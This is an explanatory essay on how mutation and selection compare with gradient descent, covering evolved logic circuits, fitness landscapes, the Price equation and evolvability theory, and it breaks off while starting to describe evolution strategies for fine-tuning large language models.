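When a system is small enough, researchers can list every mutation instead of sampling. *How many mutations does it take to evolve a new function?* (Farheen, Boroda and colleagues, 2026) simulates circuits built from NAND gates, which take two inputs and output 0 only when both are 1. The aim was to evolve a circuit that computes AND, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. A mutation rewires one randomly chosen connection, and fitness is the share of the four possible input pairs that the circuit gets right.

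The simulations began with N gates that each received both external inputs, with the circuit's output taken from the first gate. Such a circuit has 2N + 1 connections, and only three of them affect the output. The effects of a first mutation can be worked out by hand:

- Taking the output from a different gate changes nothing, since all the gates compute the same function.
- Rewiring either input of the first gate always helps, raising fitness from 0 to 0.25 or 0.5.
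- Rewiring any other connection changes nothing.

The share of mutations that help is therefore 2/(2N + 1), which is 9.5% with 10 gates and 0.1% with 1,000. None can do harm, because fitness starts at zero. If the same circuit were scored against NAND instead, it would be perfect, and those same helpful mutations would all do harm.

As the circuits evolved, Farheen and colleagues tried every allowed rewiring of the connections that led to the output and classified each as beneficial, neutral or harmful. The share that was beneficial stayed roughly constant as the circuits grew. But among all the mutations that arose and failed to spread, the neutral share approached 100% in circuits with more than about 10 gates, because nearly all of these mutations changed connections that didn't lead to the output. The number of mutations needed to reach the AND function therefore grew almost in proportion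 to the number of gates.

The team then repeated the simulations with a starting circuit in which every connection affected the output. The number of mutations needed now hardly depended on size. At around 500 gates, the fitted curves give about 3,800 mutations for the mostly idle circuit and about 50 for the new one. Idle parts protect a system from random change, but they also use up mutations that might have improved it. The near-100% neutral share results from the chosen starting circuit, and an engineer would not normally leave almost all the gates idle.

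### Damage to trained networks

Trained neural networks seem to tolerate some changes to their weights much better than others. Engineers often shrink language models by pruning, which sets many weights to zero, or by rounding, which stores each weight with fewer digits. Either can leave performance almost intact. But researchers have found that setting one particular weight, called a "super weight", to zero can leave a language model unable to produce sensible text.

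Both can be true if a few weights matter far more than the rest. Suppose a unit in a network adds up 10,000 signals, each passing through its own weight. One signal contributes 100, and each of the others contributes about 0.01, positive or negative at random. If rounding shifts every contribution by about 0.005, the total changes by only about 0.5, because most of the errors cancel. Removing 5,000 of the small contributions changes the total by about 0.7. Removing the large one changes it by 100, and every later part of the network that relies on this total receives the wrong value.

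Pruning is also usually selective. Common methods estimate how much each weight matters, often from its size, and remove the least important ones. Random removal would be much more dangerous. If a model had five super weights, removing a random half of all its weights would spare all five only about 3% of the time. Successful pruning therefore shows that a network can do without many of its weights, but not that random damage on the same scale would be safe.

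Counting the effects of random single-weight deletions would almost always miss the dangerous ones. If a model has seven billion weights and five are super weights, whose deletion would be catastrophic, a random deletion would hit one of them about once in 1.4 billion tries, so nearly every deletion might look neutral. Adding noise to every weight at once is a different kind of mutation, and it can improve some models on some tasks.

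### The counts side by side

The figures below can't be used to rank the systems by fragility, because changing one letter of a virus's genome is a much smaller edit than disabling a bacterial gene, and passing a test suite is a cruder measure of harm than growth in competition. A dash means the source gives no separate share. The neutral shares for *E. coli* are 100% minus the other two shares.

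| System and mutation | How effects were scored | Helped | No measurable effect | Harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vesicular stomatitis virus, one random letter | Fitness in cultured cells | – | – | 40% lethal; the rest lost 13% on average |
| Two viruses of bacteria, one random letter | Fitness relative to the original | – | – | 20% and 29% lethal |
| 20 viruses, 457 measured effects | Fitness relative to the original, any value below zero counted as harm | – | – | 66.8% |
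| *E. coli* ancestor, random DNA insertion | Competition in the experiment's medium | 6.8% | 72.7% | 20.5% |
| *E. coli* after 2,000 generations | Same | 4.3% | 74.7% | 21.0% |
| *E. coli* after 15,000 generations | Same | 3.2% | 77.2% | 19.6% |
| 22 programs, code copied, deleted or swapped | Test suite | – | 36.8% passed, including any improvements | 63.2% failed to compile or failed a test |
| 10-gate starting circuit, one connection rewired, aim AND | Correct outputs for four input pairs | 9.5% | 90.5% | 0% |
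| Same circuit and mutations, aim NAND | Same | 0% | 90.5% | 9.5% |

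## Can a series of small improvements get stuck?

The share of mutations that are beneficial describes only one step from one version. Building something complex takes many steps, and each change that selection keeps can alter which changes will help next. A search that accepts only improvements may therefore get stuck at a local optimum, a version that no single small change improves even though better versions exist.

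Suppose a bolt and a nut hold a machine together, and a newer thread would grip better. Changing only the bolt or only the nut leaves two parts that don't fit, so a search that tests one change at a time will reject both. Biologists call this pattern reciprocal sign epistasis, where two changes are each harmful alone but beneficial together.

### Peaks, valleys and saddles

The geneticist Sewall Wright introduced the fitness landscape in 1932 to describe this problem. He expected selection to carry a species easily to the nearest peak, but there might be "innumerable other peaks which are higher" on the far side of valleys of low fitness (quoted in Kaznatcheev, 2013, *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*). Wright wanted to know how a species could keep moving from lower peaks to higher ones.

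*Complexity and accessibility of random landscapes* (Pahujani and Krug, 2025) reports that Fisher disagreed. A peak has to be higher than its surroundings in every direction, and the more directions there are, the harder this condition is to meet. Fisher expected most candidate peaks to be saddles, where the ground rises in some directions and falls in others, as it does at a mountain pass.

The NK model, which Stuart Kauffman and colleagues developed in the 1980s, lets researchers study the disagreement by calculation. A system has N parts, each with two settings. Each part's contribution to fitness depends on its own setting and the settings of K other parts, and the system's fitness is the sum of these contributions. The contributions are usually drawn at random. With N = 10 and K = 2, each part has a table of eight random numbers, one for each combination of its own setting and those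 of two other parts.

When K = 0, the parts don't interact, so each has a better setting however the others are set. There is therefore only one peak, and every version has an uphill path to it. A random starting version has about half its parts wrong, so the climb takes about N/2 steps. *An analysis of NK and generalized NK landscapes* (2013) notes that raising K with N fixed adds peaks.

At the other extreme, K = N − 1, each part's contribution depends on all the other parts. Changing one part gives every part a new random contribution, so a version's fitness can't be predicted from that of its neighbours. Each version has N neighbours that differ from it by one change, and it is a peak if it is fitter than all of them. Since all the values are random, each of these N + 1 versions is equally likely to be the fittest, so the chance that a given version is a peak is 1/(N + 1). There are 2ᴺ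 versions, so the expected number of peaks is 2ᴺ/(N + 1).

| Parts (N) | Versions | Share that are peaks | Expected number of peaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 9.1% | about 93 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 4.8% | about 50,000 |
| 100 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 1.0% | about 1.3 × 10²⁸ |

All but one of these peaks are local optima. Pahujani and Krug point out that the formula supports both Fisher's claim that peaks become rare as the number of dimensions grows and Wright's claim that there are enormous numbers of them.

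Good peaks can be reachable even when a landscape has many peaks. Suppose a landscape is fully random, with fitness values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and two versions differ in ten parts. The ten changes can be made in about 3.6 million orders. By Pahujani and Krug's formula, the expected number of orders that go uphill at every step is 10 × β⁹, where β is the difference in fitness between the two versions. This gives 0.02 for a difference of 0.5 and 3.9 for a difference of 0.9, and detours through other versions add more routes. But a search that can't see ahead can still take an early step that leads to a poor peak, so we can't tell how often it will follow an uphill path just from knowing that one exists.

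### A landscape measured in bacteria

For most of the twentieth century, biologists could only argue about such models. *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape* (Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues, 2023) measured a large landscape directly. The team varied nine DNA letters in an *E. coli* gene for an enzyme that the antibiotic trimethoprim blocks. Nine positions with four possible letters each give 262,144 versions of the gene. They had the bacteria compete in a low dose of the antibiotic and estimated the fitness of 99.7% of the versions.

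About 93% of the versions produced an enzyme that didn't work. Papkou and colleagues analyzed a connected network of 135,178 versions, 18,019 of which worked. This landscape had 514 peaks, about as many as a completely random one would have. (Each version has 27 neighbours, so in a random landscape one in 28 working versions would be a peak, or roughly 640.) Of the 514 peaks, 408 were less fit than the unaltered gene, and only 74 counted as high.

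The team simulated a million climbs from random starting versions, and 76.5% reached a high peak, after 5.6 mutations on average. In simulations of whole populations, in which different mutants compete, 73.1% reached one. By Wright's reasoning, most populations should have finished on a low peak. The typical low peak could be reached by uphill paths from only 28 versions, while the typical high peak could be reached from 69% of the network.

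One position in the enzyme explains much of this. Nearly all working versions have one of two chemically similar building blocks there, and in 78% of the successful climbs, the population acquired one of these first. It could then reach many high peaks, because those peaks share most of the versions that lead to them. Which one it reached depended largely on chance. A thousand climbs from the same starting version typically ended on about 30 different high peaks.

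The 76.5% figure applies only to populations that start inside the network. Nearly half of all versions lie outside it, mostly because neither they nor any of their neighbours worked, and a population starting there would have no small improvement to make. The study also covered only nine letters, a tiny part of one gene, in one environment. Papkou and colleagues expect some other stretches of protein to be more constrained.

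A series of improvements can also appear blocked because someone has measured the wrong quantity. Pahujani and Krug describe a study of the 15 mutations that separate part of the original Wuhan coronavirus from the Omicron BA.1 variant. These mutations can be acquired in about 1.3 trillion different orders, and in none of them did the virus bind more tightly to human cells at every step. Omicron evolved anyway. The researchers concluded that it had spread because it evaded immunity, so tightness of binding was the wrong measure of fitness.

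### Long climbs without valleys

Wright assumed that a population would at least reach the nearest fitness peak in a reasonable time. Kaznatcheev argues that it might not, even when no valley is in the way.

A series of small improvements can take a very long time to reach the best setting even when it can't get stuck. Suppose the eight settings of three on-off switches rank from worst to best as 000, 001, 011, 010, 110, 111, 101, 100. Each setting differs from the next by one switch, so flipping one switch can improve every setting except 100, the only peak. A search that starts at 000 and always takes the smallest improvement visits all eight settings. With 30 switches ranked the same way, it would need more than a billion steps.

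A search that takes the largest improvement goes from 000 to 100 in one step, so the slowness in this example comes from the rule for choosing steps. Kaznatcheev describes single-peaked landscapes where slowness is harder to avoid. Every version can reach the peak by an uphill path of at most n steps, where n is the number of parts. But a search that picks at random among the available improvements will almost certainly need a number of steps that grows exponentially with the cube root of n. In the NK model with K as low as 2, some landscapes have starting versions from which every uphill path is exponentially long, so no rule for choosing among improvements would help.

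A climb can also be long when there are few interactions. In *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three*, Kaznatcheev and Volgering (2026) construct a chain of groups of eight variables, with each group linked only to the groups beside it. From one designated start, every uphill path takes exponentially many steps. This difficulty is particular to step-by-step improvement, since an algorithm that works from the full description of such a landscape can find the best version efficiently. With simpler interactions, which link variables only in pairs and form a branching tree, no climb takes more than n(n + 1)/2 steps for n variables, or 5,050 steps for 100 variables.

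Mathematicians constructed these worst cases, and the proofs don't show how common they are. If fitness has a fixed range, a climb of a billion steps can gain, on average, at most a billionth of that range per step. In most real populations, chance would outweigh gains that small, so the population would stall before reaching the peak.

Kaznatcheev's evidence from nature is only suggestive. In the long-running *E. coli* experiment, the bacteria were still improving after 50,000 generations in a constant environment, as he would expect if peaks are hard to reach. He concedes that the bacteria might instead be crossing small valleys from one peak to the next. Either way, slow progress is poor evidence that a search has reached a peak.

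### Ways past an obstacle

A population can drift through neutral mutations until it is one mutation away from an improvement. Van Nimwegen and Crutchfield (1999), in *Metastable Evolutionary Dynamics*, compared this route with crossing a fitness valley. They modelled a population that starts on a peak, a set number of mutations from a way to higher fitness. The population escaped orders of magnitude faster along a neutral path than across a valley. Escape could still take a long time, because the population may have to explore much of a large neutral region to find one of the few exits.

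Where no neutral path exists, the width of the valley matters much more than its depth. Most of the population stays on the peak, while occasional mutants start short-lived lines of descent in the valley. To cross, one of those lines has to collect the remaining mutations before it dies out. In the extreme case, valley mutants leave no offspring, so all the changes have to occur in a single birth and a deeper valley would make no difference. With 1,000 individuals and a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing each part, a particular pair of changes then occurs about once in 1,000 generations, and a particular set of three about once in a million.

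Drift can also make a population more tolerant of mutation, as it did with Schulte and colleagues' sorting programs. Van Nimwegen, Crutchfield and Huynen tested this in *Neutral Evolution of Mutational Robustness*, using 51,028 short RNA sequences that all fold into the same shape. The average sequence had 12.0 neutral neighbours. In simulations of large populations, the average individual came to have about 15.7, as their theory predicted.

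This effect depends on the population containing many variants at once. In Farheen and colleagues' simulations of logic circuits, mutations are so rare that the whole population shares one design at a time, and a neutral mutation has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of replacing it. Drift therefore contributed little except in the largest circuits. A computer search that keeps one parent and rejects ties gets no benefit from drift.

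Recombination, which mixes parts of two parents, can make several changes in one step. If one parent has a better engine and the other has better brakes, an offspring may get both without waiting for either improvement to arise again. This works when the parts are fairly independent. Crossing an old-thread machine with a new-thread machine can give an offspring the new bolt and the old nut, the combination that blocked the search before. Recombination also can't supply a part that neither parent has. Van Nimwegen and Crutchfield left recombination out of their model because it is hard to analyze, but they cite earlier results in which it often made little difference to populations on neutral networks.

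Wright's own solution was a population divided into small, partly isolated groups. In such a group, chance can outweigh selection for long enough to carry the group down into a valley. If the group then climbs a higher peak, its descendants can spread to the other groups. Most groups that enter a valley will be worse off, but the species can survive losing a few.

Separate populations also help by starting in different places. In Papkou and colleagues' landscape, the chance that ten climbs from ten random starting versions would all miss the high peaks is less than one in a million. Ten climbs from the same version are much less reliable, because most of the failures came from bad starting points. For 21% of the starting versions tested, none of a thousand climbs reached a high peak. A designer can also order the new nut and bolt together.

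### Complex functions in digital organisms

Lenski, Ofria and colleagues studied a chain of such steps in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003). Their digital organisms are short computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete for processing time. A program that performed a logic function on its inputs received extra processing time and so could copy itself faster. The hardest of these functions, EQU, outputs 1 when two input bits are the same. A program has to carry out many instructions in the right order to compute EQU, but it can combine simpler logic functions to do so.

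Populations often evolved complex functions of this kind. They built on simpler functions that had evolved earlier, which worked only if the simpler functions were also rewarded. No particular intermediate was essential, so different populations could evolve the same function by different routes. The first programs to perform a complex function differed from their parents by only one or two mutations, but the parents had already accumulated many mutations.

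Some steps along the way were harmful when they occurred. A slightly damaged program can survive for a few generations, and if a further mutation makes the altered code useful, its descendants overtake the rest. These are the kind of narrow valleys that van Nimwegen and Crutchfield found easiest to cross.

The experiment shows that blind mutation can build a function that no single mutation could supply. The researchers chose which simpler functions to reward, so it is weaker evidence of how often nature or an engineering problem provides useful intermediate steps. In *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014) find that on many fitness landscapes the time to reach a new function grows exponentially with the length of the genetic sequence, even when broad slopes lead towards it.

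### Do large neural networks get stuck?

Weights can change by any amount, which makes some obstacles easier to get around. In the taxi-fare model, for example, we can replace the weight w₁ with a product of two weights, a × b, as happens when a signal passes through two layers of a network. The model is then perfect whenever a × b = 2 and w₂ = 3.

The settings (a, b) = (1, 2) and (2, 1) both have zero loss, and they are connected by a curve along which the product ab stays at 2 and the loss stays at zero. Halfway along the straight line between them, the product is 2.25 and the loss is 0.29, so checking only that line would make them look like separate solutions.

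The setting (−1, −2) is also perfect, but no such curve leads to it from (1, 2). Every path between them passes through a point where a × b is zero, so the program's output doesn't depend on distance and the loss is at least 2.67. In this example, a larger network removes the barrier. With a second pair of weights, the program multiplies distance by a × b + c × d. As a and b move to zero, c × d can rise from 0 to 2, then return to 0 as a and b move on to −1 and −2. The sum can stay at 2 throughout, so the loss never rises.

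The smaller model also has a saddle point at a = b = 0 and w₂ = 7. Every slope is zero there, so gradient descent would stop. But raising a and b together lowers the loss, so a small random push is enough to get it moving again.

In 2014 Yann Dauphin and colleagues argued that saddles of this kind, rather than poor local minima, are the main obstacle in training large networks. They reasoned, much as Fisher had, that at a point of high loss the surface is unlikely to bend upwards in every one of thousands of directions. In 2018 Timur Garipov and colleagues, and separately Felix Draxler and colleagues, found curves of low loss connecting independently trained image-recognition networks, although the straight lines between the same networks crossed regions of high loss.

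Later research found that part of the straight-line barrier comes from the arbitrary order of units within each layer. Swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not what the network computes, so a layer of 100 units has about 10¹⁵⁸ equivalent orderings. In 2022, Samuel Ainsworth and colleagues reordered the units of one trained network to match another's. The loss then stayed nearly flat along the straight line between some very wide networks, but barriers remained between narrower ones.

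Large networks may still get stuck. In the random landscapes that *Evolution in the weak-mutation limit* discusses, saddles far outnumber local peaks, but there are still many peaks, and a climb is likely to end on one that isn't the highest. The low-loss curves connect networks that had already trained successfully, so they aren't evidence about runs that failed. Following these curves also requires changing many weights by small, coordinated amounts. A search over architectures or program code has no intermediate steps between one design and the next, so it can still run into the nut-and-bolt problem.

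## Is gradient descent a form of mutation and selection?

Gradient descent calculates each step, while mutation and selection work by trial and error, but several mathematical results show that under certain conditions the two methods move a network's weights along the same path on average.

### A proof for small mutations

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, prove the simplest of these results. They analyze a search that changes a single network:

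1. Add an independent random number to every weight, drawn from a bell curve with typical size σ.
2. Measure ΔU, the resulting change in the loss U.
3. Accept the mutation with probability min(1, exp(−βΔU)), and otherwise go back to the previous weights.
4. Repeat.

The search accepts every mutation that lowers the loss. It also accepts some that raise it, but larger increases are less likely to be accepted, and a higher value of the number β makes them less likely still. Physicists use the same rule to simulate particles at a given temperature, with a high β corresponding to a low temperature.

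On a small enough scale, any smooth landscape looks like a tilted plane. For every mutation that lowers the loss, there is then an opposite mutation, equally likely, that raises it by the same amount. If the search accepted both equally often, they would cancel. Because it accepts the uphill one slightly less often, a small net movement downhill remains. Averaged over all possible mutations, it is

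average change in the weights per step = −(βσ²/2) × ∇U

This is a gradient descent step with learning rate βσ²/2, plus random noise of typical size σ added to every weight.

In the taxi-fare model at (0, 0), with σ = 0.001 and β = 1, a typical mutation changes the loss by about 0.034, and the search accepts a mutation that raises the loss by that much 97% of the time. A typical mutation changes w₁ by 0.001, but the average step raises it by 0.000015. It takes 100,000 steps to add up to the learning rate of 0.05 that gradient descent used in a single step. On an even slope, the noise over those 100,000 steps would scatter each weight by about 0.3.

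Many searches are stricter and keep a mutation only if the loss does not rise, which corresponds to an infinite β. The average change is then

−(σ/√(2π)) × ∇U/|∇U|

where |∇U| is the steepness of the slope. Dividing by the steepness leaves only the direction, so the average step has a length of about 0.4σ on gentle and steep slopes alike. Some engineers rescale gradients in a similar way to keep training stable.

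### The tests and the limits of the proof

Whitelam and colleagues tested the strict rule on a network with 90 weights that had to reproduce a sine wave. They trained it once by gradient descent and 1,000 times by mutation. The mutation runs fluctuated around the gradient descent path, and their average followed it closely except for some of the largest weights. In a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 weights, the average of 100 mutation runs was almost identical to the gradient descent result. The two methods no longer matched when the mutations were a thousand times larger.

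They also tested the more lenient rule, with β = 1,000, on a wider network. A single run looked little like gradient descent, although the average of 1,000 runs still matched it. Only a higher β reduces this scatter. Smaller mutations don't, because σ² multiplies both the average movement and the variance of the noise. A search with smaller mutations needs more steps to cover the same distance, and the noise accumulates over those steps. Under the strict rule, however, smaller mutations do make each run follow the gradient more closely.

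Whitelam and colleagues conclude from the match that the two methods produce the same networks, which perform equally well on new examples. That is reasonable when the runs stay close together, as they did in these small tests. But if the runs diverge, their average may not resemble any of them.

For example, in the version of the fare model that multiplies distance by a × b, some runs near the saddle point at a = b = 0 will head for a = b = 1.41 and others for a = b = −1.41. Both are perfect solutions, with w₂ = 3. If half the runs go each way, the average network has a = b = 0, predicts a fare of 3 euros for every ride and has a loss of 18.7.

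### How much the gradient adds

The proof concerns the direction of the average step and gives little information about efficiency. However, the formula for the strict rule can be used to compare how much progress each method makes with steps of the same length.

Suppose a network has N weights and its loss has a constant gradient of magnitude g. A mutation that changes each weight by about σ has a total length of about σ√N. A gradient step of that length goes straight downhill and lowers the loss by gσ√N. The mutation goes in a random direction, so it typically changes the loss by only gσ, up or down. Selection rejects the half of mutations that raise the loss. Counting those as zero, the average mutation lowers the loss by gσ/√(2π), so the gradient step lowers it √(2πN) times as much.

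| Number of weights | Progress of a gradient step relative to an average mutation-and-selection step |
|---|---|
| 90 | 24 times |
| 7,489 | 217 times |
| 1 million | about 2,500 times |
| 7 billion | about 210,000 times |

Most of the gap comes from the factor of √N, since a random direction in a space of many dimensions is nearly perpendicular to the slope. Rejected mutations and the small gains from accepted ones account for the remaining factor of about 2.5. The lenient rule makes even less progress per step because it accepts nearly as many harmful mutations as helpful ones.

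A gradient step takes about three times as much computation as testing one mutation. Backpropagation, the standard method, works backwards through the network to find the slopes for all the weights, which takes roughly twice as much computation as calculating the loss, and the loss itself must also be calculated. For a million weights, this leaves the gradient step with an advantage of about 800 times. Backpropagation also has to store the intermediate results of every layer, while a mutation search needs only the final score and can test variants on separate machines. These advantages of mutation can matter in practice, but they do not grow with the number of weights as the gradient's advantage does.

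The number of weights can exaggerate gradient descent's advantage over random mutation. If only 100 directions in weight space affect the loss, the part of a mutation that lies outside them has no effect. A gradient step as long as the part that matters then reduces the loss only √(2π × 100), or about 25, times as much as the mutation, even in a network with a million weights. Evolution strategies score many randomly perturbed copies of the weights and move the parent along the score-weighted average of the perturbations. The possibility that few directions matter is one reason to test these methods on large language models instead of ruling them out by counting weights.

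### When there is no gradient to compute

The comparison also assumes that a gradient exists. If a program's score is the number of tests it passes, a tiny change to a continuous setting usually leaves the score unchanged, so the slope is zero almost everywhere. Replacing one statement with another is a discrete change, so it has no slope. An engineer who measures a design in a wind tunnel gets a number for each version but no formula to differentiate. Mutation and selection can use the scores in all three cases.

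When a goal has no useful slope for gradient descent to follow, engineers can sometimes substitute one that does. For example, classifiers usually train on a smooth measure of the probability they give to the right answer, because the count of right answers has no useful slope. The substitute can differ from the real goal, whereas selection can act on the real goal directly.

Some searches of this kind also learn the shape of the landscape as they go. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* describes CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that draws mutations from an adjustable bell curve. CMA-ES makes mutations larger in directions where the landscape is fairly straight and smaller where it bends sharply, so on a narrow ridge, most of the variation comes to lie along the ridge. Biological mutation has no comparable procedure for matching its distribution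 to the current landscape.

### The equations of population genetics

Biologists reached formulas that resemble gradient descent long before anyone compared the two. In 1970 George Price wrote the change in a population's average trait as

Δz̄ = Cov(v, z) + E(vΔz)

Here z is an individual's trait and v is its relative fitness, the number of its offspring divided by the population's average. The covariance measures how strongly the trait is associated with reproductive success. The last term is the average trait difference between offspring and their parents, weighting each parent by its number of offspring.

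Suppose three fare programs have w₁ equal to 0, 1 and 2, and leave 1, 2 and 3 exact copies, respectively. The average w₁ rises from 1 to 1.33, and the covariance is 0.33. If each copy's w₁ were instead 0.1 higher than its parent's, the second term would contribute another 0.1.

The covariance equals the slope of relative fitness against the trait multiplied by the variance of the trait, here 0.5 × 0.67. So the more a population varies, the faster selection moves it up a given fitness slope. If all three programs had the same w₁, selection could not change the average, however steep the slope.

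In the 1970s Russell Lande extended this to several traits at once:

Δz̄ = G × ∇ln W̄

W̄ is the population's average fitness, and G is a table of the traits' heritable variances and covariances. The equation has the form of gradient ascent, with G in place of the learning rate. G also changes the direction of movement. If the genes that lengthen a wolf's legs also make its body heavier, selection for long legs will produce heavier wolves, even when weight itself doesn't affect fitness.

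Frank's synthesis of 2025, *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, extends the pattern to most training methods. It writes every update as

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

where θ stands for the weights or traits, f is the slope of performance, M rescales it, b collects changes that do not come from the current slope, and ξ is noise. The methods differ mainly in where M comes from:

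| Process | What rescales the slope (M) | Other changes (b) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | One learning rate for all weights | None |
| Newton's method, which also calculates curvature | The inverse of the curvature | None |
| Adam, a widely used training method | A separate rate for each weight, based on past slopes | Momentum from earlier steps |
| Natural selection | The variances and covariances of traits in the population | Differences between parents and offspring |

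The shared formula makes it easier to see what changes from one method to another. It is not evidence that the methods share a mechanism, and Frank describes it as a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis. The Price equation holds for any population because it only rearranges the definition of an average. In living things, M depends on which variants happen to exist, whereas in training an engineer chooses it. Strong selection also tends to use up the variation it depends on, but a training step in one direction does not use up the ability to take another.

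### From one lineage to a population

In *Direct From Darwin*, Grimmer (2026) objects that Frank's formula is "taxonomic rather than generative", because it can label the parts of an algorithm without showing that any evolutionary process would produce them. He also objects that Whitelam and colleagues took their acceptance rule from physics. His own derivation starts from an asexual population in which individuals reproduce according to their fitness and random mutations spread their offspring evenly in all directions.

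A family descended from one individual starts with no variation, so selection has no effect in the first generation. Mutation then adds a variance of μ² in every generation. As long as the family occupies a small region of the landscape, its average moves uphill by its variance times the slope of log fitness, so the variance acts as a learning rate that keeps rising. To stop the variance from growing too large, Grimmer follows a randomly chosen subgroup instead of the whole family. The random choice adds noise to the path, with variance

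noise = μ² − (increase in the learning rate)

In a simulation of evolution, the learning rate and noise therefore can't be set independently. The learning rate can rise by at most μ² per generation, and lowering it requires extra noise. Ordinary gradient descent doesn't have these constraints, so it simulates evolution only if the right noise is added. Adam also needs a change to its momentum.

Noise from mutation can overwhelm the gradient. Grimmer tried plain noisy gradient ascent on a standard test problem with a narrow, curved ridge. The sharp curvature across the ridge limited the learning rate to 0.000003, while mutation added a variance of 0.0001 per generation. The simulation was faithful to evolution, but the lineage mostly wandered at random and made little progress.

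Grimmer's derivation also shows that a training run corresponds to one randomly chosen lineage rather than a whole population. To recover the population, he has to add up all the lineages, weighting each by its accumulated fitness. If two lineages start with equal numbers and one is 1% fitter in every generation, it will outnumber the other by about 21,000 to one after 1,000 generations. The organisms alive at the end are therefore mostly from exceptional lineages. Similarly, Whitelam and colleagues point out that if many mutation runs on a network match gradient descent on average, some must do better, and a search that copies those runs can gain from it.

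A more general argument covers many selection rules besides the one from physics. Suppose a parent produces two mutated offspring, and the fitter one is more likely to become the next parent. The average step then points up the slope if all of these conditions hold:

- Fitness depends only on the individual, and the landscape stays fixed.
- The genome is a set number of continuously adjustable values.
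- Mutations are equally likely in every direction.
- Mutations are vanishingly small.
- There is only one parent at a time.
- Offspring inherit from a single parent, without recombination.

The selection rule determines step length. If the chance of being selected rises smoothly with the difference in fitness, the average step is proportional to the slope, as in gradient descent. If the fitter offspring is always selected, step length does not depend on the slope.

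Some of the conditions can be relaxed. When mutations favour some directions, the average step leans towards them, much as G redirects selection in Lande's equation. A large population can still behave like a single parent if each mutation spreads or disappears before the next one arises. If many mutations are present at once, recombination can restore the result by mixing them so thoroughly that selection acts on each separately, provided the population never splits into species.

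On the landscape of a large neural network, that last requirement is a serious constraint. A population that reaches a saddle point may split, with some members going down each side, as in the a × b example. After many saddles, it will have divided into groups that resemble separate gradient descent runs, and the population's average will describe none of them. Recombination might hold the groups together, but crossing a = b = 1.41 with a = b = −1.41 can produce an offspring with one positive and one negative weight, which predicts that longer rides cost less. The comparison therefore works best for a single lineage, or for a population that stays in one small region.

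Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic (2023), in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, reach a similar equivalence from another model in population genetics. Grimmer reports that they also connect two observations about flat regions. At high mutation rates, organisms on a low, broad fitness peak can outcompete organisms on a high, narrow one because more of their mutated offspring survive. Machine learning researchers have found that stochastic gradient descent often ends in flat parts of the loss landscape. The similarity is suggestive, but the first effect comes from random mutation and the second from the random choice of training examples.

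### What selection can learn from scores

In 2009 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a theory of evolvability to determine which tasks selection can learn when it is guided only by how well each variant performs. He assumed that there is an ideal rule that gives the best response to every situation. An organism's performance is its average agreement with that rule, scored +1 for each match and −1 for each mismatch.

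In each generation, a mutation procedure produces a limited number of variants of the parent rule, and a limited number of experiences gives an estimate of how well each performs. If any variants beat the parent by a set margin, one of them becomes the next parent. Otherwise, the next parent comes from the variants that perform about as well as the current one. Valiant called a class of rules evolvable if some procedure of this kind gets close to the ideal rule without needing an unrealistic number of generations, variants or experiences. These numbers may grow as a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube, but not exponentially.

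Rules such as "respond when features 2, 5 and 9 are all present" are evolvable when all combinations of features are equally common, but parity rules are not. A parity rule responds when an odd number of the features in a hidden set are present. If all combinations are equally common, a guess with even one feature wrong agrees with the ideal rule exactly half the time, no better than a guess with every feature wrong. With 30 features there are about a billion possible sets, and only the right one agrees more than half the time. A learner that sees individual examples can treat them as equations and usually find the set from a few dozen of them.

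Vitaly Feldman showed in 2008 that this loss of information defines the limit. The evolvable classes are exactly those that a learner could learn by proposing functions and being told roughly how well each one correlates with the ideal rule, without seeing any examples. Many classes are learnable in this way. However, Feldman's proof relies on mutation procedures designed to carry out such a learner's queries, so it does not imply that simple random mutation would succeed. *Evolving a Vector Space with any Generating Set* (2017) says that earlier work in Valiant's model had not produced a random search that looked practical to implement.

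Gradient descent has much the same difficulty with parity. A gradient averaged over many examples is also a set of approximate correlations, and in 2017 Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed that this gradient is almost the same whichever parity rule is correct. Computing the gradient makes learning far faster where the landscape has a slope, but it helps little where the landscape is almost flat.

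### Inferences from equal average motion

When gradient descent and mutation with selection produce the same average motion, we can draw inferences about how both treat small changes near the current version. If a small change lowers the training loss, both methods will tend to make it. If a change has no effect on the loss, neither method will favour it, even if it would make a later improvement possible. This is a good reason to expect gradient descent to be short-sighted in the same way as natural selection.

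Most mutations are harmful, but this does not imply that most training steps are. The proofs assume mutations so small that, on a slope, about half of them help. They do not apply to the changes in viruses, bacteria and programs that were commonly harmful, because those changes were much larger or could not be divided into smaller ones. A gradient step is also calculated from the slope rather than drawn at random. If it is small enough, it lowers the loss on the examples used to calculate it, unless the slope is already zero.

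The two methods may also settle on different solutions. At (2, 3), the fare model fits every ride exactly, so every example gives a slope of zero and stochastic gradient descent stops, but the mutation search with the lenient rule keeps moving. According to Whitelam and colleagues, its long-run chance of being at any setting is proportional to exp(−βU). For a loss shaped like this one, that adds 1/(2β) to the average loss for every curved direction, or a total of 1 for the model's two curved directions when β = 1. With a million curved directions, β would have to be 500,000 to keep the extra loss to 1. Where many solutions fit the training data equally well, these differences in noise could determine which one a run reaches and how well that solution handles new examples.

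The proofs also leave out competitors, changing environments and the splitting of a population into species, so they are not evidence that a trained network will develop the goals of an animal.

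## Can mutation and selection train a network with billions of weights?

Since 2025, several research groups have fine-tuned language models with about seven billion weights without computing a gradient. Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already learned from a large body of text. The groups used evolution strategies, which test many mutated copies of a network in each round but keep none of them. Random mutation would seem poorly suited to models this large, because a gradient step makes more progress than an average mutation of the same length, and the gap grows with the square root of the number of weights.

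### How an evolution strategy works

Each round of an evolution strategy (ES) starts from a parent with weights w:

1. Draw N lists of random numbers, ε₁ to ε_N, from a standard bell curve. Each list has one number for every weight.
2. Multiply each list by σ and add it to the parent's weights. This gives N offspring with weights w + σεᵢ.
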